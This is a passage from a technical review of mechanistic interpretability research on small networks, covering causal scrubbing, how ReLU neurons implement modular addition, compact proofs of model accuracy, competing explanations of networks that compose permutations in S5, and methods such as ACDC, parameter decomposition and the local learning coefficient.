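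Suppose someone proposes that the program computes the right answer in hard rounds. The test may then replace a hard input with any input that should give the same output. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the program happens to output the bit that is correct for the hard one. The program therefore appears to solve half the hard rounds, and its average rises to about 2.6 points.

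*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* later tested the method on artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and explanations with the wrong order generally scored worse the more steps they got wrong. But causal scrubbing could not distinguish checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y from checking whether x is greater than y, since the two always agree for positive numbers. It also accepted some explanations whose outputs differed from the program's, because they improved the result on some inputs and worsened it on others.

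These failures make a high score less informative than a low one. If the standard account of induction were complete, the swaps should have barely changed the loss, so the score of 35% is good evidence that something is missing. An explanation that scores 89% could still have other omissions whose effects cancel out.

The modular-addition account has held up better when researchers intervene on the network. Nanda and colleagues discarded everything in the neurons' activations except ten directions, and the loss fell. A commenter on Redwood Research's post reported that the account "held up quite well" under a hand-made version of causal scrubbing, but gave no figures. Neither result shows how the MLP layer produces the ten directions.

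### How ReLU neurons double a frequency

Yip and colleagues explained this step for transformers that use the Pizza method. Their networks add modulo 59, with 512 neurons and constant attention. (Their paper calls this an attention rate of 1, but on Zhong and colleagues' scale it is 0.) The MLP layer receives a midpoint at half the angle of the sum and has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues had run every input to check that the layer does this, but had not explained how its many neurons do it together.

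Most neurons work mainly at one frequency. Write w for the angle of one step at that frequency, as before, and s for w(a + b)/2. Apart from a constant, a neuron with phase φ receives

cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(s + φ)

and its output weight for candidate answer c is proportional to

cos(wc + 2φ)

The output phase is twice the input phase. In the main network, a straight line fitted this relationship at frequency 12 with an R² above 0.99. The simpler networks used to study how neurons settle on a frequency showed the same doubling.

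The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron at this frequency, so it can wait. Without it, a neuron with phase φ contributes

ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − wc)

where φ runs from −π to π. The result follows in four steps.

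1. Put θ = s + φ. The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ + wc − 2s). It repeats every full turn, so θ can also run from −π to π.
2. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ when θ is between −π/2 and π/2, and is zero elsewhere. Only this half of the circle counts.
3. Expand the other cosine as cos 2θ cos(wc − 2s) − sin 2θ sin(wc − 2s). The sine term contributes nothing, because its values at θ and −θ cancel.
4. This leaves cos(wc − 2s) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ. Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), that integral is ½(2 − 2/3), or 2/3.

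The layer doubles the angle s, and 2s is w(a + b), so the answer is (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct sum.

The factor left out earlier can be negative. When it is, ReLU turns off the neurons that would have been active and activates those on the opposite side of the circle. Opposite neurons have input phases half a turn apart, so their output phases are a full turn apart and the integral stays the same. Only the factor's absolute value affects the result, which is why the Pizza formula contains |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

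### One neuron, one rectangle

A network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. The table shows this calculation for twelve evenly spaced neurons when c is the correct answer and one neuron has s + φ = 0.

| s + φ | Neuron's activation | Output weight | Height of each rectangle |
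|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 90° or more either way | 0 | any | 0 |

The heights add up to about 1.37. Each rectangle is a twelfth of a turn wide, or 0.52 radians, so the total area with twelve neurons is about 0.72, fairly close to the exact integral of 0.67. More neurons make the rectangles narrower.

In the main trained network, the phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. The spacing is uneven, so some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps. But when Yip and colleagues tried every input, the error was only 3–5% of the integral's average size at each of the network's four key frequencies.

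They then trained 150 more transformers with different random seeds. Of the 151 networks, counting the main one, 100 had the same dominant frequency at the input and output of every neuron checked. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Of the 100, 78 had doubled phases that fitted well (R² above 0.9) at every key frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases.

The team calculated integration errors only for those 100 networks, which together had 358 key frequencies. The error was below 10% for 295 of those frequencies, or 82%. This is good evidence that the method is common, but the sample is biased towards it because the 51 networks left out are the ones most likely to depart from it.

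### A Pizza layer with Clock-like logits

The integral predicts logits that follow the Pizza formula, but in the main network the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this discrepancy to a second, weaker frequency inside each neuron.

This second frequency is almost always twice the main one, and its phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. Treating its contribution as an integral in the same way adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). This term is the same remedy for nearly opposite inputs that Zhong and colleagues had found in their network, although there it came from separate circles.

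ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the two terms affect the logits differently. When the team kept only the contribution from |x|/2, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula explained 85%. The x/2 term moves the combined logits towards the Clock formula.

Even a Clock fit as good as the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found therefore does not rule out a Pizza-style MLP layer. Their case for the Clock depends more on their network's attention patterns and neurons than on this figure.

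### Guarantees that cost less than trying every input

Running a modular-addition network on every possible sum proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of the network. A proof measures understanding only if it takes less computation than checking every sum. To skip inputs safely, a proof has to rely on a regularity that actually exists in the weights.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this idea on a simpler task than either circuit performs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

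Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the calculation itself, run on the weights of a particular network. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts of a network random values from other inputs and measures how much performance drops on average. A proof has to allow for the values that would reduce performance the most. Low-level noise that usually cancels out can therefore have little effect on the causal scrubbing result but leave the proof with a guarantee too weak to be useful.

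The team compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows a few, with averages over the 151 networks. The last column shows how many free numbers are still needed to describe a network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Try only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
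| Try only pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Pairs of numbers, with attention reduced to a preference for larger numbers | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mix of several smaller numbers cannot do more harm than the worst of them would do alone. If the network is right on all the simplified lists made from the largest number, the last number and one other, it is right on the full list too. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

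The saving in computation grows with the size of the task. For lists of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, whereas the second strategy took under two minutes and still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained but gave weaker guarantees. Several strategies explain the table of attention scores as a single pattern, a preference for larger numbers. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern, although the relationship was loose (R² was 0.41 in the clearest case). A weak guarantee may also reflect a clumsy proof as well as a poor explanation. The two rows with 2 million operations cover the same networks, but the guarantee doubles in one because the mathematics is better.

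### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a hundred unexplained effects each change a logit by 0.1, some up and some down. If their signs are random, the total change is typically about 1, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for a change of 10. Each further layer may amplify the worst case from the layer before.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. The table of attention scores was very close to one simple pattern, which was about 620 times as strong as the next. The table is a product of several weight matrices, and simplifying each one separately would have reduced the computation needed for the proof. But the worst-case errors multiplied to several orders of magnitude more than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

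They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, an explanation could capture everything systematic about a network and still not yield a useful guarantee. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases, which would give up certainty.

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their account of the MLP layer. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications. They aimed for a bound that could be computed in roughly 70,000 steps, about what it takes to go through each weight once and each pair once.

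The rectangles make such a bound possible. For the absolute-value half of ReLU, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum errors gives a limit that holds for every a, b and c. The team also added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

| Key frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
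|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A limit below 100% is better than assuming that the integral is zero, so the explanation reduces what someone would have to check. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, partly because crowded rectangles in one place make up for gaps nearby, and the team had no quick way to prove how much these effects cancel.

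The result also doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly, because it leaves out several smaller contributions, including the linear half of ReLU and the connection that bypasses the MLP layer. A complete proof would have to bound these too, which the team left for future work.

### Which standard each circuit meets

The simple induction circuit matches what induction heads attend to and copy, but intervention experiments only partly support it. The expanded version does much better in one small model, but it is longer and less tidy. Neither version comes with a guarantee that it holds for all inputs. Redwood's scores are averages over sampled texts of 300 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, so testing them all is not a feasible alternative to a proof.

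The modular-addition account fits its main network closely and holds up under strong interventions. It explains the MLP layer best in constant-attention transformers, where the integral describes what the neurons do together and gives a partial guarantee. This does not automatically extend to Nanda and colleagues' network, where attention does some of the multiplying. Researchers have since developed compact proofs further in networks that learn to combine permutations, where a guarantee can help decide between rival explanations.

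## What happened when researchers explained the same group networks differently?

In 2023 and 2024, three teams gave different explanations of the same kind of small network. The networks had learned to combine shuffles of five objects, a task related to modular addition but harder. The first team concluded that the networks multiply matrices, and the second that they sort shuffles into sets and rule out wrong answers. Both teams had found real patterns in the weights, but the third showed that neither explanation specified the whole computation.

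### Shuffles as matrices

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every element unchanged when combined with it (as 0 does in addition), and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.

The shuffles of five objects form a group called S5, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, turns ABCDE into BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The networks receive two of the 120 shuffles as unrelated symbols and have to name the combined shuffle, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

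A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The simplest useful one for S5 is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to a shuffle made from an even number of swaps and −1 to one made from an odd number. Another uses 5-by-5 matrices of zeros and ones that rearrange a list of five numbers. Rearranging the numbers never changes their total, so mathematicians can split off the one dimension that tracks the total. This leaves 4-by-4 matrices, called the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning it can't be split further. S5 has seven irreducible representations.

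In modular addition, each frequency w maps the number a to a rotation by the angle wa, which is a 2-by-2 matrix of sines and cosines. Each frequency is therefore an irreducible representation, and a network that adds with five frequencies uses five irreducible representations.

### The first account: matrix multiplication

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the trigonometric method to any finite group. For group elements a and b, ρ(a) is the matrix of a, and ab is the combination of a and b.

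1. The embeddings convert the two inputs into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply ρ(ab) by the inverse of ρ(c) and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is called the trace.

For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score. For the standard representation of S5, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer matches ab on all five objects and scores 4, while a wrong answer matches on at most three and scores 2 or less.

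The main S5 network had 128 neurons and used only the sign and standard representations, whose traces explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Chughtai and colleagues could also read the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations. When they removed the standard representation's ρ(ab), the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the loss of 4.79 from giving every answer the same probability.

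Step 2 was the weak point. In the neurons used for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 77%. The paper explained how ReLU neurons multiply in one dimension, but not how they multiply 4-by-4 matrices.

The representations used also varied across 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The team called this weak universality, meaning that networks share a general method but implement it with different representations.

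### The second account: ruling out cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six objects, and found that most neurons respond only to which coset each input belongs to. In S5, a typical coset consists of the 24 shuffles that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

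Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the combined shuffle moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves the object in place 1 to some other place or leaves it there. The second shuffle moves whatever is in a particular place to place 5. The combined shuffle makes the full move only if the place where the first shuffle puts the object is the place from which the second shuffle fills place 5.

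The neuron can compare the two places by giving places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its input is the value of the place the first shuffle moves the object to, minus the value of the place the second shuffle brings it from, so the input is zero if the places match. If the places are 2 and 4, the input is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron fires, and its output weights lower the logits of all 24 answers that would move the object from place 1 to place 5. If the places are 4 and 2 instead, the input is −4 and ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs other neurons to detect that mismatch.

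The 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify every shuffle, so a network can find the answer by elimination. Other neurons do the same with other subgroups. Every network also had at least two neurons that tracked whether the result was even or odd.

More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. Removing the rest left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

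Stander and colleagues rejected the matrix account because it does not predict this pattern and because they found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the sign representation. They also noted that S5 has 156 subgroups but only a few irreducible representations, so the two descriptions cannot match one to one. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons whose cosets came from the same family of related subgroups.

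They could also explain why the logits had looked like traces. A network that counts how many of these cosets contain both the right answer and a candidate is counting the objects that both shuffles send to the same place. That count is the trace of the standard representation plus 1. So a network could avoid multiplying matrices and still produce exactly the logits that the matrix account predicts.

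### The third account: vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that the two earlier accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons. They found that each neuron uses vectors from a small set, which the representation's matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners trade places. For the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

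A neuron measures how far a vector extends along one fixed direction. Five vectors give five numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. A full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and all these neurons share the same direction and therefore the same five numbers. The circuit works because of both facts, which the coset account leaves out.

Each candidate answer makes five moves, one for each object, and each move has a neuron that counts against it. For the right answer, all five neurons receive zero, so none of them fires. For a wrong answer, the five inputs are differences between the same five numbers in two different orders, so they add up to zero. If the numbers are all different, some inputs are not zero, so at least one is positive and its neuron fires. The right answer therefore always scores highest, even though a single neuron can fail to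 fire on a mismatch.

This computation also differs from taking a trace. If a wrong answer swaps the destinations of two objects, the trace is always 2. The circuit's penalty is the difference between two of the five numbers, so in this example it ranges from 2 to 8, depending on which objects are swapped.

Wu and colleagues prove that an embedding has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it uses a single representation and is constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. They also describe how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons fit together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which extends cosets to approximate cosets, later described the coset result as refuting the matrix account's claim to universality. Wu and colleagues' proof supports the milder conclusion that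 the first team correctly identified the representations but not how the neurons use them.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper. S5 has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest set has 5 vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other representation needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. The size of the smallest set is a better predictor than dimension of how often networks learn a representation.

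### Tests that the wrong account can pass

Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation with causal experiments as well as observation. They changed the networks in ways that should either break a coset circuit or leave it working, and the results matched their predictions. They wrote that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data", and said that only the causal experiments had made them confident.

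Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so the network cannot be using cosets.

| Change | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
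| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 to the activations | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 to the activations | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction on both tasks. Opposite results could have counted against the coset account, but these results were weak evidence for it.

Stander and colleagues found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account did not predict. But the same change also lowered the loss in the modulo 53 networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, the x/2 part of ReLU cancels across neurons, leaving only the |x|/2 part, so using the absolute value doubles the useful signal.

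### Judging the accounts by their guarantees

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the accounts into compact proofs. They trained 100 networks on S5, each with 128 neurons. From each network, their program builds an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised version and the most that the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. An input counts towards the guarantee only if the lead is larger than this limit.

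With the vector account, the first calculation takes very little compute. In the idealised network, every pair of inputs produces the same 120 scores, attached to different answers, so running the network on one pair gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

| Method | Average time | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
| Vector account | 0.75 seconds | 50.4% |
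| Coset account | not reported | 0% |

The time for the vector account excludes finding the vectors in each network. The team ran this step several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee. This is legitimate because a wrong description of the weights can only weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95% for 45 of them and zero for many of the others. When every input was tried, the networks' average accuracy was 100%, so the low guarantees are not due to mistakes by the networks.

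Of the 55 networks without a strong guarantee, 45 visibly don't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons do not all share one direction. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so they may have learned a worse solution. Others lack neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues suggest that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer neurons, much as the Pizza's MLP layer approximates an integral, but they did not confirm this. The remaining ten or so networks appear to fit the explanation, and their weaker guarantees may come from the proof's conservative bounds.

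All 100 networks use single representations and have neurons that are nearly constant on cosets, including the 45 that the new account does not fit. Checking only for those two patterns would have shown nothing unusual about these 45, and the difference emerged when researchers tried to prove a guarantee.

The zero for the coset account is harder to interpret. That account does not specify which values the places should have, how large the output weights should be, or what the network's output bias does, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for much of this in their proof. They acknowledge that a cleverer proof might do better. They did not build a proof from the matrix account, which does not explain the ReLU step.

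The vector account fits other groups less well. It did not fit 48% of the networks for shuffles of four objects, or 78% of those for A5, the group of 60 even shuffles of five objects.

### Which parts later theory confirms

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training produces some of this structure. They studied networks whose neurons square their input, trained on every pair of elements from a finite group. In a close approximation of early training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation (or a pair of mirror-image ones), and its input and output weights align in the way Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem does not establish that the neurons' vectors form a small set that the group permutes, so it does not explain the coset pattern. The proof that the resulting network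 gets every answer right covers only groups in which the order of the elements being combined does not matter, although experiments suggest the result holds for other groups.

Researchers also found that wide networks learn higher-dimensional representations more often, because random starting weights contain more of them. This seems to conflict with the preference for small sets of vectors in S5. The difference may arise because a network with 128 neurons has too few neurons for many large circuits, while a very wide one has enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists which representations a network learns as an open problem, since researchers can still identify them only after training.

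Cosets do predict what a network loses when it lacks certain representations. For example, the sign representation distinguishes even shuffles from odd ones, but not the 60 shuffles within each set from one another. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tested networks on S5 with every representation removed except the sign and the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every shuffle. Random guessing within the correct set of 60 would get about 144 of the 8,640 test pairs right. The study calculated the exact number for each of four random data splits, with results ranging from 144 to 167, and every trained network matched the number for its split.

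In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the task to longer sequences. They proved that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. The number of neurons such a network needs to combine k elements perfectly grows exponentially with k. They also constructed deeper networks that avoid this growth by combining neighbouring elements in pairs, which takes about log k layers.

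## Why are interpretability methods checked against these circuits, and what have the checks found?

Researchers test interpretability methods on induction heads and modular addition because they already know much of what a method should find there. In a large language model, a method may return a plausible diagram or list of features, but researchers usually have no known answer to compare it with. On the two small circuits, methods have often found the main parts. The results of some methods have depended heavily on arbitrary settings, and some apparent errors come from gaps in the reference answer.

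### What a good test case needs

An interpretability method should be checked against an answer found by other means. It also helps if researchers can check every input, retrain the network with little compute to see whether a result recurs, confirm the answer by intervening on the network, and download the same weights as everyone else.

| Requirement | Induction heads | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
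| Answer known independently | Yes for the two-head circuit, but trained heads use other paths too | Yes for the waves and the final scores, but researchers dispute some steps between them |
| Every input can be checked | No | Yes |
| Cheap to retrain | Yes on artificial tasks | Yes |
| Confirmed by intervention | Partly | Largely |
| Public weights | Yes | Yes |

Retraining these small models takes little compute. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 in just over seven days on ordinary processors, or about 20 minutes each. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained induction models with about 200,000 parameters in a few minutes each on a single graphics card. Models trained on ordinary text take longer, and their induction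 circuits are the least tidy.

Mathematicians can also write down exact solutions to modular addition for networks whose neurons square their input. The reference answer for those networks therefore does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a trained model.

### Searching for a circuit automatically

People found the early circuits by removing one connection after another and watching what happened. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. It tests each connection in turn, starting at the output and working back towards the input.

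1. It replaces what the connection carries with the value from a different prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour under study.
2. It measures how far the network's predictions are now from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it puts the connection back.

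The connections that survive are the proposed circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that usually reproduces the network's behaviour less well.

For induction, Conmy's team used a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, apparently the same model Redwood Research had studied. At the level of detail they chose, the model has 305 connections. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens as test texts and counted only predictions of the second B in patterns of the form A B … A B.

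The team looked for circuits with few connections and a low divergence rather than comparing the results with the textbook circuit, so the test did not rely on earlier work being complete. By this standard, ACDC was slightly better than two older pruning methods once circuits had more than about 20 connections. One older method learns which parts of the network to keep, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the other ranks heads by an importance score.

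As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran all three methods on a network with randomised weights, which has no induction circuit to find. All three reached a much lower divergence on the trained network, so they were detecting real structure. But the two older methods could also improve their scores on the randomised network, especially when they replaced activations with zeros. The researchers took this as a sign that these two methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

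ACDC was sensitive to the order in which it tested heads. On the induction task, it gave better results when it tested them in increasing order of index number, although these numbers are arbitrary. Redundancy would explain this. If two heads do the same job, ACDC can discard whichever it tests first because the other still does it, and the remaining head then looks essential. Trained transformers often contain several interchangeable induction heads, so a single run may return only one of several equally good answers.

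According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), later algorithms fall into several families, and most circuit discovery still builds on replacing activations. One popular approach, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once instead of testing each one separately.

Even with faster searches, it is still hard to choose between the circuits they return. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran ACDC and three later methods with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed. It then compared circuits of the same size from the same method by their faithfulness, meaning how well each reproduces the network's behaviour when the rest of the network is given replacement values. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse in a separate comparison. How often this happened, and how serious the mistakes were, depended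 on the kind of replacement. The divergence in the ACDC test on induction is also a measure of faithfulness, so a good score there is only moderate evidence that the search found the right connections.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding mechanisms in the weights themselves. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Any given input should need as few subcomponents as possible.

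In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tested stochastic parameter decomposition on a toy induction model with two attention layers of one head each. The input was a string of random tokens with a special marker inserted at a random place and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker.

The method trains a small helper network to give each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each position. It then scales the subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. An importance of 0 means the subcomponent can be fully on, fully off or anything between without affecting the output. Christensen and Smith gave the helper network the other tokens in the text as input, because the same word can matter in one place and not in another.

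The decomposition found almost exactly the expected two-step circuit. In the first layer of that circuit, the token after the first marker attends to the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token.

| Weight matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they are mainly active |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer queries | 1 | Token after the first marker |
| First-layer keys | 1 | First marker |
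| First-layer values | 1 | First marker |
| Second-layer queries | 1 | Final marker |
| Second-layer keys | 1 | Token after the first marker |
| Second-layer values | 11 | Token after the first marker |

The second-layer values need more subcomponents because they carry the answer, which could be any of 128 tokens. About five of the 11 were active at a time. With only the important subcomponents, the model's predictions diverged from the original ones by just 0.0001.

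The decomposition also showed how the first head finds the preceding position. Its key subcomponent lines up each token with the position encoding of the next one. Removing the position encoding from the query at the token after the marker reduced that token's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09.

The decomposed model matched the original less closely inside the network than in its output. Attention patterns in the second layer diverged by only 0.002, but those in the first layer diverged by 0.385. One possible reason is that training and decomposition counted only the final prediction. The first head's attention at most positions does not affect that prediction, so the decomposition did not have to preserve it. This would not hurt performance on the task, but it means the decomposed model does not fully describe the original head. Christensen and Smith caution that ground truth is hard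 to establish even in toy transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

The task is also easier than ordinary induction because the repeated token is always the marker. The second layer only has to recognise that one token, so a single subcomponent is enough. A general induction head must match every token with itself and with no other, and a single subcomponent is too simple a matrix to do that. The result shows that the method can recover the two-step route, but it doesn't show how the method would describe this general matching.

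Sparse autoencoders instead break activations into features, writing each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The closely related transcoders do this for what an MLP layer computes. Christensen and Smith present parameter decomposition partly as a response to problems with these methods, such as one feature splitting into several when the dictionary changes.

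Understanding these circuits does not fully determine which features an interpretability method should find. A modular-addition network represents a number as a point on several circles. A dictionary could describe that point with a few directions around each circle, or with a separate feature for each of the 113 numbers. Both might reconstruct the activations well, and the trigonometric account does not determine which is correct. Induction heads pose a similar problem because the circuit account describes how information moves, not which features represent it.

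### Detecting a circuit as it forms

The local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, measures how complex a trained network is in a particular sense. It depends on how many nearby settings of the weights have almost the same loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the coefficient and c and m are constants. With two weights x and y and a loss of x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², then y can change freely. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ drops to 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights can vary without doing harm.

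Researchers cannot compute the volume directly in a real network, so they sample random weights near the trained ones and see how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. If the coefficient can detect circuits, it should change when the induction heads form. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

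| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

Other training runs gave similar divisions. The method located the formation of the circuit without using any knowledge of induction, unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues built from their network's key frequencies. But the curve did not show what was forming, so Hoogland and colleagues had to use established scores for previous-token and induction heads to find out. They could not explain why the coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that the model was becoming simpler just as the circuit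 began to form.

On ordinary text, the previous-token head formed first, probably because it already helped predict common phrases. It formed last in the artificial tasks described earlier, because it had no use there outside the circuit.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calculated the coefficient for one head at a time and for one kind of text. On computer code, the curve for one of the model's two induction heads peaked several thousand steps after the other's. To check this, the study removed each head in turn and found that in-context learning improved when the remaining head's curve peaked. This is a stronger success than matching a known date, because the overall loss had not clearly shown two separate events.

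### The same measure on modular addition

Results on modular addition have been mixed. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob made some of the first learning coefficient estimates for this task at a hackathon in October 2023 and described them in *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. A commenter objected that the curve of these estimates during training did not show when the network started to generalise. The curve rose more steeply at around that time, but the falling training loss could have caused this.

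A larger test gave a clearer pattern. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1,024 squaring neurons to add modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. After the networks had memorised their training sums, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums rose. The team calculated the coefficient from the training sums alone, so it provided evidence of generalisation that training accuracy did not.

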